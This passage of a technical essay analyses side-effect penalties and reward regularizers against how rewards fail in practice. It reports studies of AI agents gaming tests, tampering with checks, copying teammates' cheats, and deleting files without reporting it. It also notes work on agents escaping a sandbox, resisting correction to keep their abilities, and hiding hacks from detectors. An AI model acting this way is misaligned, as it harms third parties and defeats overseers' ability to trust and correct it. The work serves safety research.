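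Turner and colleagues (2019) tested AUP in five small grid worlds and found that the version with simulated delays gave the best outcome in all five. AUP failed in two worlds with the starting state as its baseline and in one with the inaction baseline. It also failed in one world when it penalized only losses, and there the agent disabled its off switch.

### Worst case or average?

To read such a penalty as a threat model, suppose the true reward is the proxy plus an unknown term u about things the proxy omits. Let V_u(s) be the most that the agent could still achieve under u from state s. If it has moved the world from s′ to s, the loss is V_u(s′) − V_u(s). A designer who doesn't know u can subtract the largest loss over a set U of possible omitted goals or the average loss over a probability distribution:

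$$r-\lambda\max_{u\in U}\big(V_u(s')-V_u(s)\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad r-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_u\big[V_u(s')-V_u(s)\big]$$

Using the maximum loss across possible omitted goals gives a robust problem, in which an adversary picks the omitted goal after seeing what the agent did. Using the average loss gives a Bayesian problem. If only one of 100 equally likely goals involves the vase, and breaking it loses 9 points under that goal, the maximum loss is 9 points and the average is 0.09.

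Taking the maximum is too cautious if the set contains every conceivable goal. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) proves a bound on how much a change can matter under any reward between 0 and 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, a change that takes one step to make and one step to undo alters the attainable total by at most 1 point out of a possible 100. If each takes ten steps, the bound is 9.6. But an irreversible change can reduce the total by all 100 points, because one conceivable goal is to remain in exactly the state the agent left. The unrestricted maximum therefore gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, which was also the problem with the crude measure.

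Relative reachability and AUP both average over goals, but they take the positive part or the absolute value for each goal first, so a gain under one goal can't make up for a loss under another. This brings back an adversary. Writing ΔQᵢ for the change under goal i,

$$\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_i|\Delta Q_i|=\max_{|c_i|\le\lambda/n}\ \sum_i c_i\,\Delta Q_i$$

The adversary chooses how much people care about each ability, and whether they want more or less of it, within a separate limit of λ/n for each goal. This is the same duality that turned a separate budget for each feature into the Lasso. Turner and colleagues distinguish AUP from robust optimization because they don't assume a designer can write down the set of possible rewards, but the auxiliary goals and λ imply such a set.

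A side-effect penalty based on reachability misses any harm that doesn't affect what the agent could do later. For example, a robot that reads a private letter on its way across the room incurs no penalty for reading it, because every state remains as reachable as before.

### A game in which the objective arrives late

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) derives a trade-off of this kind from a game in which a designer knows the true reward and the agent knows only a probability distribution over rewards. The agent learns nothing more about the true reward until a random time t, when the designer reveals it. The agent pursues it from then on.

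1. Until time t, the agent's actions can't depend on which reward is the true one. What it expects to earn is therefore given by the average reward over the distribution, r̄.
2. At time t, the agent does as well as it can from wherever it is. Averaged over the possible rewards, this is worth V̄(s_t).
3. The agent should therefore maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i<t}\gamma^i\,\bar r(s_i)+\gamma^t\,\bar V(s_t)\Big]$$

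If the designer has the same chance p of revealing the reward at every step, the best policy until the reward is revealed maximizes r̄(s) + (p/(1 − p))·V̄(s), with future steps discounted by (1 − p)γ. The penalty strength λ is thus p/(1 − p), so in the game it depends on how soon the designer is likely to reveal the reward. Turner and colleagues had loosely interpreted λ differently in 2019, as the designer's belief about how wrong the proxy might be.

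Suppose that walking through the vase saves the robot 0.2 points and that there is a 10% chance the revealed goal will be worth 10 points less without the vase. Breaking the vase therefore lowers V̄ by 1 point. With γ = 0.99, if the correction comes after an average of 10 steps, the expected loss is 0.91 points and the robot should go around. If it comes after an average of 1,000 steps, the expected loss is 0.09 points and the robot should break the vase. If the correction never comes, keeping options open has no value.

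For the penalty to be right, several conditions must hold:

- The designers eventually notice what the proxy omits and tell the agent. A fixed λ also requires the chance of this to be the same at every step.
- The timing doesn't depend on the agent. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent trying to preserve its abilities may prevent people from correcting it.
- The proxy equals the average of the possible true rewards. A proxy that ignores vases is right only if vases don't matter on average before the correction.
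- The distribution gives each possible goal the right probability. The 2020 work by Krakovna and colleagues corresponds roughly to one in which every state is equally likely to be the target.

Turner and colleagues also rewrite the objective as a penalty relative to a baseline policy. But the baseline term is the same whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The solution to the game can therefore include interference. Krakovna and colleagues had found this problem when they rewarded an agent for its average ability to complete future tasks. In their simplest example, the world changes irreversibly from one state to another unless the agent blocks it. With γ = 0.99, the agent blocks the change unless tasks that need the new state are at least 100 times as likely as tasks that need the old one.

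Their remedy was to imagine a second agent that follows the baseline policy, and to reward the real agent only for future tasks that both could complete. In deterministic environments, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability, and they proved that it never rewards interference. They left the question open for environments with chance events. In the sushi restaurant, the agent took the dish in every episode without this restriction and never with it. In a harder puzzle with three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, but a neural network approximation reduced side effects from 3 per episode to about 1.

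In their 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't derive AUP or relative reachability as solutions to the game. They instead scored AUP by the game's criterion in two small grids, using 1,000 random true rewards and the correction at step 10. In the grid where the danger was pushing a crate into a corner, AUP beat an agent without a penalty on 78% of the rewards. In the grid where the danger was bumping into a person, it won on only 49%, and they didn't know why. A variant without the absolute value behaved exactly like AUP, even though, as written, it penalizes gains in ability and rewards losses. These grids are evidently too simple to test the theory's details.

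### Larger environments

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli ran a harder test in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of living cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain cells and none for sparing the fragile green patterns nearby. Random auxiliary goals would have been too hard to learn, so they trained a network to compress each view of the game into a single number, which served as the only auxiliary reward. The table compares AUP with the PPO algorithm run without a penalty.

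| Task | Reward | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green patterns | Higher | 28% of PPO's |
| Create cells, more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Remove cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% |

Agents trained with a simpler penalty, on every cell that differed from the starting state, did as little damage as AUP or less in the three static tasks, but they earned less reward. When cells appeared at random, they usually earned no reward. The starting state is a reasonable baseline only in a world that doesn't change by itself.

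AUP worked with a single, nearly arbitrary goal, which is encouraging but doesn't fit the averaging explanation very well. Under that explanation, more auxiliary goals should cover more of what the proxy omits, but AUP did worse than expected with four or eight. The researchers suspect that the ability to achieve one goal correlates strongly with the ability to achieve others, and that the penalty may also have helped the agent learn the main task. They tested agents on the levels used in training, and damage tended to increase with the number of levels.

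More recent work keeps parts of this design. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalizes only negative effects. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's penalty to language-model agents. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from other evaluators and adjusts λ as failures occur.

Side effects remain common in current agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on 201 office tasks and checked whether they changed anything they had no authority to change. They did so in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal. The rate was highest when instructions were ambiguous, but it still averaged 8.4% on tasks that were difficult for other reasons. The benchmark specifies what the user has authorized, so it can count harm that doesn't reduce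 the agent's later options. Some practical safeguards also rely on explicit information. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a protocol that lets providers label a tool as destructive, and a guard that blocks hard-to-reverse actions.

### Objections to impact measures

Researchers call these penalties *impact measures* or *impact regularizers*. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans object in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that doing nothing isn't always safe. If an agent is driving on a highway, inaction causes a crash. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed in 2018 that such an agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee would also spill in the crash if the agent did nothing. They suggested a better default, such as following the road, but conceded that one is hard to define without referring to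 the task.

Lindner and colleagues also argue that no existing baseline handles offsetting properly. An agent should close the door it opened but shouldn't put the rescued vase back on the belt. The inaction baseline allows both, and the stepwise baseline encourages neither. One proposal is to use the inaction baseline and keep rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays complete. They reply that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting could also outweigh the side effects of the completed task. Many tasks have no clear point of completion, and an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to resist being switched off.

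Choosing the auxiliary goals is also difficult. In the small grids, five random goals were enough to protect the crate, although none of them was the true one. The real world has far more detail that nobody cares about. One commenter on Turner's forum question *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* worried that random goals would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Small actions also have large, unpredictable consequences. For example, taking a different route to work can change which people are born. Every action has a high impact if the penalty includes such effects, but the agent may cause them deliberately if the penalty leaves them out.

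Lindner and colleagues expect an agent in such a world to cause harm if λ is small enough to let it act, and otherwise to do nothing. There was a hint of this in SafeLife, where the agent stopped moving when the researchers raised λ far enough. The same commenter suggested choosing auxiliary goals that cover a broad sample of what people care about, which should be easier than learning human values in full. Another doubted that it would be much easier, and thought that designers who had learned that much about human values could do without the penalty. Rohin Shah, in a 2019 newsletter quoted in the replies, thought it would be hard for any measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still leave the agent useful.

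### Does soft optimization avoid these objections?

In the discussion of *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Lawrence Chan suggested checking whether the objections to impact measures also apply to methods such as the KL penalty. Jeremy Gillen replied that most don't. The exception was a worry that the system might "drift off the rails". Gillen hoped that early, restrained systems would help people find a more permanent solution to this. Gillen also argued that impact measures treat one particularly bad symptom, while soft optimization addresses the underlying problem that searching for high scores selects overrated actions.

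For single decisions, I think Gillen is mostly right. A quantilizer needs no list of omitted goals, because its limit on expected harm holds for any harm that is never negative. Its baseline is what people do, so a car that imitates drivers stays on the road. Air molecules don't affect a penalty that compares only the probabilities of actions, but they could affect a penalty on occupancy measures, which compares the states that policies visit. If the description of a state reveals everything the agent has done, that penalty counts harmless differences in behaviour along with harmful ones.

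Soft optimization gives little protection against harm that the reference policy already causes fairly often, just as a weak KL penalty can't stop a hack that the model already uses. Krakovna and colleagues made a related objection in 2020, that quantilizers will still take harmful actions some of the time. But a side-effect penalty applies in full however common the behaviour is, as long as the behaviour affects one of the abilities that the penalty measures.

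## Do these assumptions match how rewards go wrong in practice?

How much the gaps in each regularizer's protection matter depends on which errors occur in trained models. Four questions decide whether a regularizer suits an error:

- *Is the error rare under the reference policy?* Distance penalties allow for large errors only on behaviour that the reference policy seldom shows.
- *Is it independent across cases?* Ensembles and corrections for flipped labels rely on separate mistakes that cancel.
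- *Is it bounded?* Every guarantee needs a limit on the error, either for each response or on average.
- *Does it stay fixed during training?* The theorems take the scoring rule as given, so a response must earn the same score at the end of training as at the start.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 support the answers below, though the evidence for extrapolation error is thinner than for the rest.

| Kind of failure | Rare? | Independent? | Bounded? | Fixed? |
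|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | No | Yes | Usually | On average |
| Extrapolation error | Usually, at first | No | If the score has a cap | Yes |
| Omission | Often not | No | No | Yes |
| Shared bias | No | No | Usually | Mostly |
| Tampering | Not on hard tasks | No | No | No |

### Noise and extrapolation error

Random noise does little damage when an automatic check supplies the reward. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites experiments by Plesner and colleagues, who randomly flipped pass and fail verdicts and found that flipping up to 15% of them hurt training little. At that rate, a right answer earns 0.85 on average and a wrong one 0.15. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but the right answer still earns more on average on every task.

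These flips cancel out because every attempt gets a new random draw. They affect common responses as often as rare ones, so a distance penalty isn't what makes them harmless. Errors that a reward model learns from noisy human labels aren't redrawn on each attempt. If a tired rater misjudged the only comparison on some topic, the reward model may repeat the mistake whenever the topic comes up, no matter how many training steps follow. More labels would reduce this error.

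Extrapolation error best matches what the distance penalties assume. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by Zhao and colleagues that language models acting as judges accept non-word symbols and generic opening phrases. A reference policy that has learned to answer questions would presumably almost never reply with only a symbol. But a judge that accepts a symbol on one question may well accept it on the next, and reward models trained on the same data often share such errors.

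### Omission is common, and its harm has no cap

An answer key checks only the final answer. *ContextRL* (2026), a training method for models that handle both images and text, used a reward model with additional context to judge whole responses. In one pass through the training data, 20,600 of about 230,000 responses (8.9%) reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. If every response this reward model accepted also had the right answer, about 15% of the responses an answer key passed would have had faulty reasoning. Repeating the check doesn't average out this error, because an answer key never checks the reasoning.

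Agents can also damage things that their instructions don't mention. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test by the AI security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a shared cache. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

Users complain about destructive actions much more often than about test tampering. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model classified 17.2% of them as destructive actions and 1.2% as test tampering. Nobody verified the reports, and people notice a missing file more easily than a rewritten test, so the true ratio could be quite different.

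Capping the score doesn't limit the error caused by what the proxy leaves out. If the task gives at most 1 point but the agent destroys something worth 50, the proxy can overrate the result by as much as 51 points.

### Raters who reward what convinces them

In the 2024 talk, Dragan described a study of tasks where the researchers knew the true reward. Training on human feedback raised the human evaluators' ratings of the policy but lowered its true reward, apparently because its answers became harder to evaluate.

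*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in how assistants word their answers. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of responses, an increase of 48% over the starting model. On the Marketplace benchmark, all four kinds of misleading language studied became considerably more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (misleading people with true statements). On political questions, weasel words increased by about 9.8% and the other three by 4% to 6%. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues, based on incentives rather than new measurements, that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one because the confident answer seems more complete.

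Weasel words are ordinary language, so a policy can use more of them without moving far from the reference policy. If a habit spreads from 20% to 30% of answers and nothing else changes, the KL divergence is about 0.03 nats. With λ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.0014 points.

If the raters' preferences stay the same throughout training, the error on any given answer is fixed. But the average error soon rises above what developers measured beforehand if training favors answers that are harder to judge.

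### Tests that accept the wrong programs

Automatic checks have shared biases too. A weak test suite errs only by accepting wrong programs, and it accepts the same ones every time. Zhang studied how this affects training on 250 programming tasks that came with about three tests each. One copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on these tests, and another trained on a different set with about 105 tests per task. Neither copy had a KL penalty, and Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

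The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points. They accepted 2,821 programs that the larger set rejected, and an audit confirmed that about 48% of these, by weight, were wrong. Yet on new tasks, the model trained on the weak tests ended only 0.2 points behind the model trained on the larger set, with a statistical upper limit of 0.75 points on the gap. The untrained model already wrote such wrong programs, and they did not become more common during training. The error was neither rare nor random, but it did almost no harm, at least over 400 steps with small models.

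Other researchers have seen much worse results. *Countdown-Code* (Li et al., 2026) reports that reinforcement learning amplified a hack that a very small amount of contaminated training data had introduced. The hacking also carried over to unrelated programming problems, although it was less frequent on the harder ones.

Li and colleagues offer an explanation in *Wrong the Same Way*. It depends on how many prompts accept the same wrong answer. Reinforcement learning usually compares each reward with the model's average. Let V be the share of attempts that pass the check, and let u be the share of problems on which a particular wrong answer passes. Where this answer passes, it earns 1 − V more than average, and where it fails, it earns V less. A single set of weights serves all the problems, so these pushes combine. If the model gives the wrong answer equally often on every problem, they add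 up to

$$u(1-V)-(1-u)V=u-V$$

A wrong answer that passes on 40% of problems therefore tends to become more common while the model's pass rate is 30%, and less common once it reaches 60%. This simplification leaves out other effects of training that can be about as large.

The researchers tested the idea on a tiny model that solves 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the check accepted the right answer and one wrong answer, so its error rate never changed. They varied only how many problems shared a wrong answer. Before training, 12.8% of rewarded answers were wrong. After training, the share was 2.5% when no two problems shared a wrong answer and 16% when all 64 shared one. The 16% figure varied too much between runs to establish an increase. But with GRPO, the share rose by 66 percentage points. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing a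 wrong answer made no difference.

A KL penalty works against both effects, because the best policy under it keeps the reference policy's mix of right and wrong passing answers. Raising λ to 0.3 removed the suppression of wrong answers that passed on only one problem, which lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Li and colleagues suggest that Zhang's errors were mostly specific to single tasks, whereas editing the test file, the hack in *Countdown-Code*, works on every task. They haven't tested this explanation on language models, and it doesn't fully account for why Zhang's wrong programs held steady instead of declining.

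How often a model uses a hack before training is also a poor predictor of when the hack will become dominant. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with loopholes, and noted the step at which at least half of a model's answers used the loophole. A model that hacked more often before training could take much longer to reach that point than one that rarely did. Models reached it sooner when they made more attempts per problem. Training can reinforce a hack only if it appears in an attempt, and a hack with a probability of 0.1% per attempt has a 1.6% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts and a 6.2% chance in 64.

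The damage may also extend beyond the tasks with the flawed check. Li and colleagues summarize a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as finding that reward hacking in production training generalized into broader misalignment. The lower bounds derived for penalties apply to the true reward on the training prompts, so they don't cover behavior that a model learns there and carries over to other tasks.

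Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate. These estimates are quite uncertain. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

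The figures combine several kinds of failure, including tampering. They also describe finished models, so they can't separate the effect of a penalty from everything else the developers did. But a finished model may serve as the reference policy for further training. If it already cheats in 8% of runs, the KL penalty's uncertainty set lets the proxy overrate cheating by at most 2.5λ, and if it cheats in 62.8% of runs, by at most 0.5λ.

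### Tampering

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a 2025 Palisade Research experiment in which language models had to beat a far stronger chess engine. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly, but it hacked the environment in 88% of runs, in one case by editing the file that stored the board. The older o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of runs. Tampering can thus be the usual response when a model can't succeed honestly, and a KL penalty protects least in that situation.

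Attempts to prevent tampering can change its form. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. They passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Strict instructions not to cheat reduced the rate of cheating from 33% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions toward probing the test infrastructure. The models tested were already trained, but an agent in training could adapt in the same way, so a list of known exploits would soon be incomplete.

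Such counts probably miss some cases. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models cheated on cyber tasks in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute calls its estimates lower bounds because its automated monitor may overlook some instances.

Tampering also spreads from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, and 34% still cheated when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. On a new problem with no shared record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those whose earlier record had been empty.

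This is a problem for the KL penalty, which compares the policy with the reference policy in the same context. Suppose the context includes a teammate's accepted cheat, and the reference policy would copy it 94% of the time, as Vaid's agents did. A policy that always copies it then incurs a penalty of only 0.06λ.

The harm may also fall on people outside the task. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Capping the test's score would not have limited the harm to Hugging Face.

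### Which regularizers cover which failures?

In the table, "theorem" means a proof covers the failure under conditions that could plausibly hold, and "experiment" means only test results support the regularizer. "No" means there is neither such a proof nor supporting test results.

| Regularizer | Noise | Extrapolation error | Omission | Shared bias | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Theorem | Theorem, for small errors | Experiment | No | No |
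| Chi-squared penalty or ratio cap | Theorem | Theorem | Theorem, if harm is rare | No | Theorem, if tampering is rare |
| Ensemble of reward models | Experiment | Experiment | No | No | No |
| DPO with a supervised term | Theorem | Theorem | No | No | No |
| DPO corrected for flipped labels | Theorem | No | No | No | No |
| Sharpness penalty | No | Experiment | No | No | No |
| Side-effect penalty | No | No | Experiment | No | No |

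Some of these entries are open to dispute:

- *KL penalty, noise.* The proof by Kwa and colleagues requires errors that are independent of true reward and have light tails.
- *KL penalty, extrapolation error.* The floor allows the error to grow only with the logarithm of a response's rarity, and real errors may grow faster.
- *KL penalty, omission.* In the pandemic simulator of Laidlaw and colleagues, whose proxy left out political cost, the penalty kept true reward far above the level reached without it.
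- *KL penalty, shared bias.* At best, the penalty keeps the reference policy's mix of right and wrong passing answers, so wrong ones still become more common as the pass rate rises.
- *Ratio cap, omission and tampering.* A policy that picks from the top 1% can make a behaviour up to 100 times as frequent. If the reference policy tampered in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's test, the guarantee would allow tampering in 80%.
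- *Ensemble, noise.* A convergence theorem exists, but its general bound is far too loose at common penalty strengths.
- *DPO with a supervised term, noise and extrapolation error.* The proof covers a shortage of comparisons, not biased raters.
- *Sharpness penalty, extrapolation error.* The penalty worked against stray brackets, but the theory gives only a lower bound on the proxy's error.
- *Side-effect penalty, tampering.* An agent can easily restore a test file it has rewritten, so the change hardly affects what it can do later.

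No regularizer in the table covers shared bias. Each one defines normal behavior using the reference policy, the reward models, the human comparisons or the state of the world, and the first three can all contain the bias. A side-effect penalty avoids that problem because it uses the state of the world, but it doesn't measure whether an answer is misleading.

### The case for using them anyway

Several regularizers help a lot even though the theory behind them doesn't describe the whole problem. When a fallible language model graded answers to school mathematics problems, a KL penalty raised true accuracy from 2% to 56%. Ensembles of reward models needed only a small KL penalty to prevent a decline in true reward, while a single reward model needed a much stronger one.

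A penalty can also work when developers haven't correctly identified how the reward goes wrong. The KL penalty's floor holds for any error in the uncertainty set, whatever its cause, so developers don't have to foresee which responses will fool their reward model. This helps in a first training run, when nobody knows yet what the hacks will be.

Even a penalty that only delays a hack gives developers time to notice it. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva built a simulator that learns from a few small training runs and predicts when a hack will take over under a new training plan. Its median prediction was off by 11%, whereas estimates from five real runs of the same plan were off by 24%. Developers who know roughly when a hack will take over can stop training before then, provided they can detect the hack in the small runs the simulator learns from.

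Regularizers are also only one layer of protection. Developers can add monitoring, better instructions and tests before release, and the 0.8% rate for GPT-6.2 Astra shows that frequent cheating isn't inevitable, regardless of how much the penalties contributed. But the layers' failure rates multiply only if the layers fail independently. If the people who audit a model prefer confident answers as much as the people who trained it, neither group will catch that bias.

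An unnecessary penalty can also hurt performance. In Li and colleagues' experiment, training would have suppressed the hacks anyway, and adding a KL penalty against them lowered accuracy by almost 16 points.

### Repairing the reward where no penalty fits

Developers have to change whatever produces the score to fix shared bias, or tampering that the reference policy can already produce. New human labels on the current policy's responses correct extrapolation errors, because they add those responses to the reward model's training data. They correct a bias only if the new raters have more time, knowledge or tools than the old ones.

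Developers can look for weak checks before training. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and flagged those that passed the original tests but failed extra tests. The tasks with flagged solutions were largely those where training later rewarded wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

The choice of which errors to repair also matters. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of wrong answers from what the check accepted. One removed a wrong answer that passed on every problem, and the other removed wrong answers that each passed on only one. Removing the widespread error gave 8 points more accuracy at a low learning rate and 38 points more at a higher one.

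Fixing loopholes has limits too. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva cite reports that loopholes have begun to appear faster than developers can filter or fix them. They also warn that a model may learn to hide its hacking if a detector becomes part of the reward. They instead leave the problems as they are and change the order in which the model sees them. Presenting easy problems before hard ones made hacking worse, but the orders their simulator selected let training run almost twice as long before hacking took over.
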